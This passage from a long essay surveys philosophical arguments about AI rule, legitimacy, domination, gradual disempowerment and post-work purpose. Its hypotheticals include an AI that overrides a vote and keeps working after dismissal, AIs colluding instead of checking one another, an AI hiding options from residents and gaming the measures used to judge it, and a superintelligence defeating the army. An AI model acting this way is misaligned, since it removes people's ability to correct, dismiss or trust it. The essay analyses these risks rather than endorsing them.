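Landru's citizens did authorise it once. Slater replies that an employer who tells her assistant to decide everything has no complaint against him, but she may still feel that she has no part in the decisions. He thinks a nation, like a person, has to exercise its autonomy over a long period, so the public needs regular votes and more than an occasional say. He would let an AI write laws if the public voted on them and could learn why the AI chose them over the alternatives. At least some people would have to understand the explanation well enough to pass it on. An AI could easily meet this condition for a speed limit, but perhaps not for a plan for the whole economy.

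### Decisions nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that a government can lose legitimacy because its citizens no longer understand it. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions and understand them. This can happen without machines seizing power. A tax office that audits whomever a program selects is already a small example. Danaher is more interested in programs whose reasoning people couldn't follow even if nothing were secret than in secret data collection, which many people object to.

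He illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. A program assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free, so very different products end up side by side. This reduces waste, but workers need the program to plot a route to the items in an order. No one person can follow how the system works, although everyone understands its purpose. Danaher thinks public decision-making could become just as hard to follow through a series of sensible improvements.

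Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both. People don't need to know every detail of a program that finds likely tax evaders, but they need to know more than its purpose. They must be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses. Danaher sees several obstacles to insisting on simpler programs. Companies and governments guard their code, and programmers often can't tell why a machine-learning system produced a result. Each new program also works on top of many others, so understanding one explains little.

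Some critics of technology want to block or sabotage such systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since people rely on the same technology every day. He also doubts that it would be right. An understaffed revenue agency that gave up its algorithms would catch fewer tax evaders and leave less money for public services. Algorithms might also treat people more fairly. When choosing whom to search for weapons, a carefully built program might avoid prejudices that an official doesn't know he has.

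Danaher is nearly as doubtful that people could keep the algorithms and still stay involved. Human reviewers can't check reasoning they can't follow. If only specialists can follow it, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back epistocracy. Drugs or implants might make ordinary people as clever as the cleverest people alive, but some algorithms would be too complex even for the cleverest. Citizens could turn their own cameras and sensors on the authorities, but the extra data wouldn't improve their understanding.

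Each citizen might also have a personal AI to explain the government's AI. Danaher compares this to the human-computer teams that played the best chess when he was writing. Strong players tended to overrule the computer when they should have deferred to it, so the best teams were not the ones whose humans understood chess best. Merging human minds with machines might restore understanding, but Danaher finds the idea speculative and doubts that citizens would remain separate people.

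He thinks the most promising plan combines review with enhancement. The law would restrict governments to algorithms that experts can understand, and enhancement would let everyone else catch up with them. He is not optimistic that this could happen in time. And as Rost observes, a superintelligence that governs better because it can think in ways people can't would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in ways people can follow.

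### Does an AI owe anyone an explanation?

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on political philosophy on the subject. A standard that philosophers designed for human rulers may not suit a machine. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues against Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public, not because opacity is illegitimate in itself. For example, a minister who refuses to explain a demolition order fails in her duty to the people who live in the house.

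Volkov argues that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense. If they aren't, the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to them. He concludes only that opponents of AI rule need new arguments, not that AI rule is legitimate.

Volkov's reply works best if an AI is less like the minister than like a river, which owes residents no explanation when it floods their street. That comparison is strained, because a superintelligence could know exactly why it chose the street and could answer questions about it. The council that put the AI in charge would also have duties, just as a minister would still have hers if she drew addresses out of a hat or let a machine choose them.

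Blaming the council becomes harder once the AI has ruled for two centuries and everyone who installed it is dead. A standard from the philosopher Seth Lazar might still apply. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he argues that governing power must be something people can widely know about and, if necessary, challenge. Because this standard applies to the power itself, residents could invoke it without first proving that the AI had duties.

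### Trusting a record

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people could sometimes accept authority much as they take medicine without understanding the chemistry. In *The Problem of Authority*, he defends the service conception, under which an authority is legitimate over someone if obeying it helps her do what she already has reason to do, better than she would by deciding for herself. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour has reason to avoid the rocks, and will avoid them better by obeying the local pilot.

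Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies this account to government decisions by AI and describes two more parts of it. Under the dependence thesis, the authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it commands. Under the pre-emption thesis, an order replaces their own weighing of those reasons. This matters when, for example, the pilot wants to pass to the left of a rock and the captain would have passed to the right, because a compromise would steer the ship into the rock and sink it.

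Raz's account is more favourable to AI rule than Estlund's or Danaher's because the captain does not have to understand the pilot's reasoning. But the captain needs grounds for believing that the pilot is good. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* explains that people must be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate, and criticises Raz's account over this condition. For an AI ruler, the obvious grounds would be its record.

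An AI's record is easy to check in some areas. If an AI takes over a hospital queue and deaths among 10,000 waiting patients fall from 500 a year to 400, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the AI also claims to have cut the risk of a catastrophic war from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of a century without such a war would be 37% at the old risk and 61% at the new one. A century without one would therefore be weak evidence for the claim, even though preventing such wars is far more important than managing queues.

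Rost considers Raz's approach the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI ruler, but he sees further difficulties with it. The AI's actions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise. The AI could also anticipate and influence the measures by which people judge it. People might try to choose better measures, but the AI may be the only one able to tell whether a measure captures what they value. A well-meaning AI would not abuse this position, but people would have trouble telling it apart from one that did.

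Raz also excluded matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Even a perfect matchmaker has no authority over whom someone marries. Raz's conditions do not settle whether a country's laws belong in the same category. A democrat could say that they do, while an epistocrat would put them with the harbour.

### Rost's six tests

Rost examines bounded superintelligent authority, his term for a much more modest arrangement than Bartlett's. It has five defining conditions. An AI that is far more capable than any human or human institution across a broad range of government work holds a defined role within a larger system of government. The constitution limits the AI to a particular domain, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else. Human institutions can constrain,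 suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role. They must also reauthorise that role at regular intervals.

He then sets six tests, and a proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate. The table gives his findings.

| Test | Question | Problem with a superintelligence | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can its authority be justified to citizens? | Its reasons may be beyond human understanding | New political theory |
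| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand answers and impose penalties? | Overseers may be unable to judge its answers, and it may evade penalties | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system able to resist | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power over them? | Its power comes from the gap in ability, which reforms don't close | New political theory |
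| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | It does almost everything better, so its role tends to grow | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Everything it does fails at once | Better institutions |

Rost classes the problems with accountability and corrigibility as contingent, because they depend on the limits of present technology. The other four are structural and would persist however engineers built the system. He thinks better institutions might fix the problems with subsidiarity and resilience.

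Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should do only what lower ones can't. Suppose an AI checks treaties so well that parliament gives it control of the customs service, and later of trade policy. Every vote is democratic, but parliament is left with little to decide. The AI might also exceed its role in an emergency and receive approval afterwards because it succeeded, or expand its role because nobody can say exactly where trade policy ends. Rost proposes constitutional limits that are hard to change, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes over boundaries. For resilience, he also suggests using several AIs that check one another. But people who couldn't understand any of these AIs might struggle to tell whether they were checking one another or cooperating.

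Legitimacy is a harder problem, Rost argues, because a superintelligence's reasoning might be incomprehensible and not just opaque. The company behind COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, kept its workings secret, but people could have understood them. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it. A superintelligence might rely on steps that no human could follow even with full access to them. Rost accepts that his verdict would change if its reasoning were merely opaque, since opacity would be an engineering problem. He also thinks non-domination needs new theory, because Philip Pettit's account assumed that rulers and citizens had roughly comparable minds.

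These weaknesses are more dangerous together than separately. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint her, so one check can make up for another. Suppose three checks each catch 80% of bad decisions. If they fail independently, 8 in 1,000 bad decisions get past all three. If they all rely on the same committee's understanding and miss the same decisions, 200 in 1,000 do. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together because each depends on people being able to evaluate the AI for themselves.

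An obvious objection is that tests drawn from democratic theory were bound to fail a ruler cleverer than its citizens. Rost replies that the tests produce different results for different existing institutions. Central banks, for instance, largely pass the accountability test, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. The tests can therefore distinguish between human institutions, but a committed instrumentalist would still reject the requirement that a ruler's reasons be accessible. Rost's better answer is that the instrumentalist also needs an independent way to notice bad results. He suggests confining an AI's authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes, which would allow it to run the hospital queue but not to decide on war.

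### Whose achievement would it be?

Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI. This seems plausible for some of them. Brennan's test divides citizens into those fit to vote and those unfit, which may insult those judged unfit, and it lets those who pass favour people like themselves. Under an AI ruler, all citizens would have the same status, and the AI would have no relatives to appoint to office.

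Donahue uses this result to look for a flaw that every form of epistocracy shares. In his Collective Moral Achievement Objection, he argues that epistocracy gives a people, as a group, too little opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Someone ruled by an AI could still be brave or generous, but her country could not correct its own injustices.

In 1791 the House of Commons rejected a motion to end the British slave trade. Campaigners organised petitions and boycotted sugar, and enslaved people rebelled, most famously in Jamaica in 1831. Parliament ended the trade in 1807 and in 1833 voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire. If an AI had ruled Britain in 1791 and abolished slavery by decree, the law would have been just as good and would have come more than forty years earlier. But the British public would not have brought it about, and might have gone on believing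 that slavery was acceptable.

This is hard to defend as a reason to prefer the vote. About 800,000 people were still enslaved in the colonies when the Act took effect in 1834, and many others had died in slavery since 1791. An AI that left them enslaved so that the British could free them would have prolonged their suffering for an achievement that was mostly other people's, since the enslaved had no vote.

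Donahue's argument is more persuasive when the people who gain the achievement also bear the burden. Suppose a town votes for its own scheme to look after its elderly residents, which works as well as the AI's but costs everyone 5% more. The townspeople might reasonably pay the difference to have done it themselves. Achievement can justify some inefficiency in a case like this, but not serious harm to people who had no part in the decision.

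An AI could also stop an injustice and leave people to deal with the consequences of that injustice. When Britain abolished slavery, Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved, so even if an AI had freed the slaves by decree, the British would still have had much to put right. People might count creating a good AI ruler as an achievement too, but their grandchildren would inherit the ruler without having achieved anything themselves.

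### Questions without an answer to find

Slavery was wrong whatever voters thought of it, so an AI could have been right about it before they were. Other political questions may have no correct answer for a better mind to discover. Innerarity (2024), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, argues that AI cannot take over politics, rather than that it should not. In his view, people and machines decide in very different ways, and people are at their best in the strictly political part of politics. He does not expect better data or faster computers to change this. For the same reason, he thinks people should not expect enormous political benefits from AI.

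This argument is vulnerable as a claim about ability, because planning and persuasion are a large part of politics and a superintelligence by definition outperforms people at both. It is stronger as a claim about the nature of political questions. An AI could predict how many lives each hospital site would save, and even which site would win a vote. But if saving the most lives and serving a neglected district are both reasonable aims, and neither is the correct one, the AI has no correct choice to discover. In that case, Estlund may have conceded too much by accepting that there is a standard for judging political decisions apart from the procedure used to make them. Without such a standard, superior knowledge cannot produce a more correct choice of aim, and the argument for epistocracy fails whether or not knowledge confers authority.

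Few decisions consist entirely of such questions. Building a hospital on a flood plain is a mistake whatever its purpose, and an AI could rule that site out without choosing between the aims. People could then vote on the rest, and Slater's reason for wanting their authorisation would still apply, because they would have to live with the result. But they would first need to agree on which questions have correct answers, because if the AI decided that, it would also be deciding how much people could vote on.

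## Whether people could still refuse or remove an AI ruler

Suppose a city agrees on which questions residents should decide. The AI rules out hospital sites on the flood plain, residents vote on the rest, and the council may dismiss the AI at any time. For forty-nine years the AI respects every vote. Then residents choose a site that the AI expects to lead to forty deaths, so the AI builds the hospital somewhere safer. The council dismisses the AI, but it keeps working. Residents now know that the AI had followed their votes only because it chose to. Some philosophers would say that residents had been unfree even during the forty-nine years when it respected every vote.

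### Domination without interference

This view comes from republicanism, a tradition in political thought unrelated to the American party. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, holds that a person is free only if nobody dominates her. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's three conditions for domination. One party must be able to interfere with another, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make.

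A landlord who can evict his tenant whenever he likes meets all three conditions. He can put her out, nothing obliges him to consider her interests, and where she lives would otherwise be her own choice. He still meets them if he is fond of her and never evicts her, and she may laugh at his jokes to stay in his favor.

Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when the powerful party can interfere as it pleases, without having to follow what the affected people themselves think their interests require. A tax inspector also interferes with people, but the law limits what she can take, and they can appeal. Republicans can therefore accept government if people can effectively contest its decisions. On the rival view, negative liberty, a person is free as long as nobody actually stops her from doing what she wants. By that standard the tenant is free, and so were the city's residents until the AI overruled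 them.

### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers had control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed and, with luck, might be kept as pets. Most researchers who worry about this try to make it more likely that a superintelligence would be kind. Sparrow argues that this misses the point, because a friendly superintelligence that could override people would dominate them even if it never did so. Their freedom would be like that of a dog with the run of the house, which lasts only as long as the owner allows.

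One reply is that the AI would only carry out people's wishes, as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for people's own aims, but he thinks a government's power is compatible with liberty only if it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify its power in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Writers on friendly AI generally expect that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to restrain it. If they are right, an AI that consulted everyone would do so only because it chose to.

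Another reply is that engineers could build an AI that never wanted to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas. He answers that such a machine could still harm people if it wanted to, and that freedom requires a machine that could not want to. He doubts that a machine limited in this way would count as an agent, or that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also warns that the machine's fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own.

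A resident planning her life has little reason to care whether the AI ruling her society never will want to harm people or never could. Fixed aims are a more serious concern. If engineers in 2040 fix an AI's idea of a good life and people in 2140 disagree with it, those people have lost the power to change their society, even though the AI is as kind as ever.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He predicts that people would try to please a superintelligence, as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them. That seems less likely if the AI is reliably kind. But the test assumes that people can sense when someone has power over them, and a persuasive AI could make them feel like its equals when they were not.

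### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should want nothing to have power over them in Pettit's sense.
3. If they should want that, they should also want there to be no friendly superintelligence.
4. So people should want there to be no friendly superintelligence.

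Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God. To avoid disputes between religions, he uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's description of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne derives God's perfect goodness from these traits. Such a God would interfere only for good reasons and might consult people first, but people could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Sparrow's doubt about agency does not distinguish God from the superintelligence. God cannot want to do wrong, and most people cannot bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, yet both count as agents. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasons should therefore also want God not to exist.

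Luck expects many people, including some who don't believe in God, to resist that conclusion. He avoids it by rejecting the first premise, not by denying that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. He thinks we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons.

Luck supports this with a story in which technology makes humanity decadent and fearful, and people decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. The aliens die if humanity's AI cannot act against human interests, but if it can, it stops the attack. The second future is better, although people in it are less free. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy. He accepts that adults are not children, and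 uses the example only to show that domination can be permissible.

The story shows that losing the freedom to exterminate others is no great loss. But an AI strong enough to stop a war against the aliens would also be strong enough to set the retirement age, and people would have to rely on its restraint. Pettit could accept a power to prevent attacks if citizens controlled how the AI used it, but here they could not.

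The comparison with God is also weakest where people most need reassurance, which is on whether the ruler is good. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas an AI would be good only if its developers had succeeded in making it so. People can also decide whether to build a superintelligence, while they have no say in whether God exists. Some unbelievers would happily accept the conclusion that Luck expects people to resist, such as the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who compared life under God to a "celestial North Korea".

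Luck and Sparrow both think a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but they disagree about whether that is always regrettable. Luck is not confident that it would be the right kind of ruler, while Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets.

### Control by whoever owns the AI

No one controls Sparrow's AI, but the same problem arises if someone does. The 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. Suppose DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the project's head decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the AI defeats the army, and if Congress orders DARPA to hand over the AI, DARPA refuses.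 Even if the AI worked exactly as its controller intended, democracy would survive only if that controller allowed it to.

Thousands of people had to build, guard and deliver the atomic bomb, and many of them could have refused to help a usurper. The bomb also could not collect taxes or run a ministry. These limits weaken one reader's objection that the United States has had the bomb for decades and remained a democracy, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on it, did not take over. The same reader argued more persuasively that officials would probably see a project approaching the power to take over and take control of it first. The outcome would then depend on how quickly the AI improved and how closely the government was watching.

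The essay describes two ways democracy might survive. In one, AI improves slowly and many groups control it. In the other, the superintelligence protects democracy and refuses any order that would violate people's liberties. Laws could require developers to train it to do this and to open the training to inspection. But the AI would have to resist later attempts to remove this commitment, so nobody could correct a mistake in that commitment. This conflicts with corrigibility, one of Rost's six tests. It would also prevent people from replacing democracy with any better system they invented.

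A commenter asked why a benevolent superintelligence should follow fixed rules, since people want the rule of law mainly because they don't trust their governments, and rules sometimes give bad results that a wise ruler would avoid. Pettit's theory suggests that fixed rules would still matter because they let a resident show that her ruler has broken one. If the only rule is that the ruler does what is best, she can appeal only to her own judgement, which is worse than the ruler's.

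### Several AIs checking one another

Slow progress would protect democracy only if each new AI were too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one combined. Suppose a thousand cities each run an older system, and a new system is as strong as 300 of the older ones. The cities can restrain it if more than 300 of them act together. If it is as strong as 3,000, even all the cities together cannot. The essay argues that control of AI would probably never spread so widely, because the best systems run on supercomputers, developers have strong reasons not to share them, and wide distribution makes them easier to misuse.

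Even a stable balance between AIs might do little for people. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each worried that the others were growing too strong. They preserved the balance by each taking a piece of Poland, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. Medieval towns often did better out of rivalries between kings and nobles. A king who needed money would sell a town the right to govern itself. The townspeople could withhold that money, whereas Poland's neighbours could take what they wanted without the Poles' agreement.

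Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that everyone might have an AI that represents their political interests. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a researcher replied that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. He imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a treaty that no human had thought of. But they might instead compete to make threats they could not withdraw, while the weaker side rejected a complicated settlement for fear that it would eventually lose all its power. He was unsure whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

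Having several AIs would be more useful to people if any AI that caught another exceeding its role had to report it to a human body with the power to act. Suppose an auditing AI tells the city council that the planning AI has hidden a possible hospital site from residents. If the council can give the planning work to a third AI, the audit has restored the residents' choice. But if dismissing the planning AI would also shut off the city's water, the council can only complain, and the report gives residents no more control than if the AIs had settled the matter among themselves.

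### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could also lose this kind of bargaining power gradually, without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's participation, and that they will be under less pressure to serve people if AI can provide what people now provide. Here we set aside the assumption of a single well-meaning ruler, because the AIs in this account do what the firms and ministries that use them want, and none looks after humanity as a whole.

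Firms depend on workers. A supermarket that treats its staff badly loses them, and a strike can close its shops. Once machines do the work, employees lose their wages and the power to make decisions at work, such as refusing to buy from a supplier whose factory is unsafe. People still have influence as customers if they have money to spend. But if machines buy more and more of what other machines produce, human customers become a smaller part of the market.

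Culture has depended on people to create it and keep it alive. A custom that stopped its followers from feeding themselves would not have lasted long. That limit disappears when nobody's work is needed, which Davidson considers one of the best points in *Gradual Disempowerment*. AI systems could also produce most of what people watch and read, and learn which weaknesses keep them watching. Producers would still want people's attention, but they could get it without doing people any good.

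States need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and enough public consent to avoid a revolt. Louis XVI summoned the Estates General in 1789, after 175 years without a meeting, because he had run out of money. If taxes on people's wages and spending provide 80% of a state's revenue and half of the taxpayers refuse to pay, the state loses 40% of its revenue. If those taxes provide only 5% because the rest comes from AI companies, the same protest costs the state 2.5%.

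In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines a government in which people still vote and representatives still approve budgets, but only by ratifying AI recommendations they can't assess. Officials would bypass human judgement because it was slow and expensive, and people would gradually lose the skills they needed to challenge the AI.

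### How the losses reinforce one another

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. People who lost their jobs might vote for a tax on machines, but a government that relied on AI companies for money and advice could be reluctant to impose it. They might protest, but the programmes they watch could persuade them that handing over decisions is progress. They might start a newspaper, but their readers would have no wages to pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of influence could be worldwide and permanent, and could even lead to extinction, because people need a lot of land and energy that could be used for other things. They do not think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

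The process could begin with individual workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers what would happen if people working with AI produced work that reflected human values less faithfully than people working alone. If they also worked faster, competition would favour them, and more of the important work would drift from what people value.

Cultural losses may be the hardest to notice. A worker knows when she has lost her job, but *Memetic Capture* (2026) points out that people judge their culture by preferences it gave them. If AI changed those preferences, people would want different things and feel no loss. Protests, boycotts and elections would then help little, because they depend on people noticing that something is wrong. This argument is almost impossible to test, because it predicts a contented population and a good culture would produce one too.

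### Replies to the gradual account

Davidson thinks that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need either AIs with bad aims or a small group of people ending up with everyone else's power. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Truthful AIs could invest for them, and governments could heavily tax anything AIs earned for themselves. As the main customers, these owners would also influence the culture that AIs produced. The main countries and AI companies have only dozens of leaders between them. These leaders could ask an honest AI whether they were losing control, and would have strong reason to cooperate if it said yes.

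He guesses that two outcomes are each about ten times as likely as AI with good aims leaving every human powerless: a few people holding extreme power in a world with such AI, and AI with bad aims causing a catastrophe. He calls his notes very rough. But even if he is right, this is little comfort to most people, because a nurse who has no say in how her country is run is not much better off if a few dozen executives do.

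Defenders of the gradual account answer that legal ownership can become a formality. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but the King can't decide how to spend them. The example also weakens their argument, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was beheaded in 1649. By contrast, a shareholder whose AI handles all her investments might never have to choose whether to fight.

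Davidson also questions whether a handover would be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, so they could get more of what they want if a well-meaning AI decided for them. This is the same argument from results discussed earlier, and Sparrow's objection applies here too.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat people too much like spectators, describing only feedback that makes matters worse and paying little attention to movements that might reverse it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. Jedlička thinks people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form one political bloc and those it has harmed another. The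 conflict might begin before very advanced AI exists, because people would act in anticipation of it. He also expects results to vary by place, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does.

Jedlička's examples show why timing matters. The Luddites had little lasting effect, as he acknowledges, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike, because studios still needed people to write scripts. Workers who are no longer needed can't threaten to stop working, so they would have to rely on votes, protests or sabotage. His objection is therefore convincing about the coming years but less so about a society that no longer needs human work.

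Davidson thinks a gradual problem would leave time to respond. Sahoo is more pessimistic. In his simulations, people lose the ability to regain control within 15 to 20 years, and formal ways to challenge decisions only extend this to between 25 and 35 years. These numbers come from equations he chose, not from the record of any government. Still, they illustrate the real danger that an appeals board is useless if nobody on it can understand the case.

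He recommends deliberate inefficiency, with protected budgets for long-term planning and a requirement that people deliberate on some important decisions themselves. For example, a town could have its own planners design one building in five. Some of those buildings would be worse, but the planners would stay good enough to recognise a bad proposal, and the town would keep the ability to take back control. By the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people's disempowerment would become permanent if they lost that ability, even if they remained prosperous.

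### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, get most of their money without needing much work from their citizens. The usual examples sell oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them with future states that live on revenue from AI, and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out. These two countries are therefore a better comparison for a society of abundance than the paper suggests.

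*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared how heavily 113 states relied on oil exports between 1971 and 1997 with how democratic they were, allowing for other influences such as Islam. Oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This pattern fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because farming needs many workers and usually pays private producers, while mining needs few workers and often pays the state.

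Ross tested three explanations. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. Finally, growth from oil may not produce the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Earlier case studies offered some support for the first explanation. One found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. Another found that when Jordan's income from foreign aid and from workers abroad fell in the 1980s, pressure for political representation grew. But the political scientist John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand democracy.

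In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil makes countries less democratic. A comparison between Saudi Arabia and Denmark may pick up differences that existed long before anyone drilled for oil, so they used records going back to 1800 and statistical models that in effect compare each country with itself over time. They found no evidence that oil had this effect. Venezuela, for example, became a major oil exporter in the 1920s and a democracy in 1958.

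In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and models. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attributed this change to governments in developing countries capturing oil profits in the 1970s, most of which had previously gone to foreign companies. Even so, the effect does not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

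Norway is the best-known exception. In Ross's ranking of countries by reliance on oil in the mid-1990s, it came sixteenth, between Syria and Iran. Its fuel exports were worth about 13% of its national output, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. But Norway achieved universal suffrage in 1913, when women won the vote, and drillers did not find the first large oilfield until 1969. Its voters already knew how to remove a government when the oil money arrived. Andersen and Ross's result concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, so it gives no reason to expect an established democracy to collapse.

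### How far the comparison carries

Norway's experience with oil is less reassuring about AI than it looks, because oil gave the state a second income without making its citizens unnecessary. Norwegians still work, and their government still needs their taxes and their labor in its hospitals and army.

Even the Gulf monarchies have had reason to fear their people. In early 2011, as protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending, including money for housing and jobs. In Bahrain, where many of the police are foreign recruits, the rulers suppressed protests with the help of Saudi troops. A state with automated police would not need to placate its people with spending or recruit police from abroad, so the evidence from oil states may understate the danger.

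The comparison with rentier states may overstate the danger in one respect. Rentier states usually get their money from foreign buyers, but AI companies might earn most of theirs at home and pay it to private owners. Rulers would then depend on those owners, who could demand a say in government even if nobody else could. Andersen and Ross's findings suggest that who receives the profits matters at least as much as where they come from.

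A tax on AI would pay for public services, but it would also give the government an income that doesn't depend on its citizens, much like an oil state's. The government could instead give people shares in the AI companies and tax their dividends. Citizens would then have tax money to withhold again, as long as the government couldn't take the shares back. Norway's voters had a say in the rules for their oil money while the state still needed those voters. People who want the same influence over AI revenue would probably have to secure it before machines replaced them at work.

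## Purpose when machines do everything better

If people secured a share of AI revenue before machines replaced them at work, they would have an income but would still lose the status, daily routine and sense of purpose that *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) counts among the other benefits of a job. An accountant who lost his job might look for these elsewhere, by training for a marathon, learning Italian or spending more time with his daughter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if machines made such efforts unnecessary as well.

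### Deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have developed superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. He calls the loss of paid work in such a world shallow redundancy. He is more interested in deep redundancy, in which human effort is unnecessary in leisure and self-improvement too.

At present, the accountant can pay someone to do his cleaning but not his running. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes Bostrom's example of tiny robots that would condition people's bodies while they slept. The accountant could still run, but he would no longer need to. He would not need to study Italian either if an AI could edit his brain to add the language. That would be much harder because, as Bostrom told Bi (2025) in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, the machine would have to read perhaps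 trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encoded, and change them without damaging his other knowledge or his personality. People might therefore still need to study after machines have taken over most jobs.

Parenting is a more painful example. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes an AI nanny that is always responsive and has just the right flaws. If the accountant's daughter would be better off with the nanny, he does her some harm whenever he insists on "D.I.Y. parenting". But Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the sources of purpose most likely to survive. An AI could make the father's help with homework redundant, but if a robot secretly took his place, the girl would lose her connection to a particular person, even if nobody ever noticed.

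In *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith sets out Bostrom's series of utopias. The first has good government and culture, the second has abundance, and in the third nobody has to work. The fourth is deep redundancy, in which people don't even have to brush their teeth. In the last, which Bostrom calls plastic, they can also reshape their bodies and minds as they please. Yudkowsky complained that the Culture's Minds replace humans as the main characters, but deep redundancy would go further and leave people with little practical part even in looking after themselves.

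In a 2024 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia*, Bostrom compares practical needs to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape. The accountant used to get up at seven because he had rent to pay and a child to take to school. Without such needs, something else would have to structure his days.

### Pleasure, golf and other people's wishes

Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is a culture of leisure. It would educate people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts, and to develop their talents without an employer. Hammerton finds this persuasive, partly because Bostrom offers historical precedents for it.

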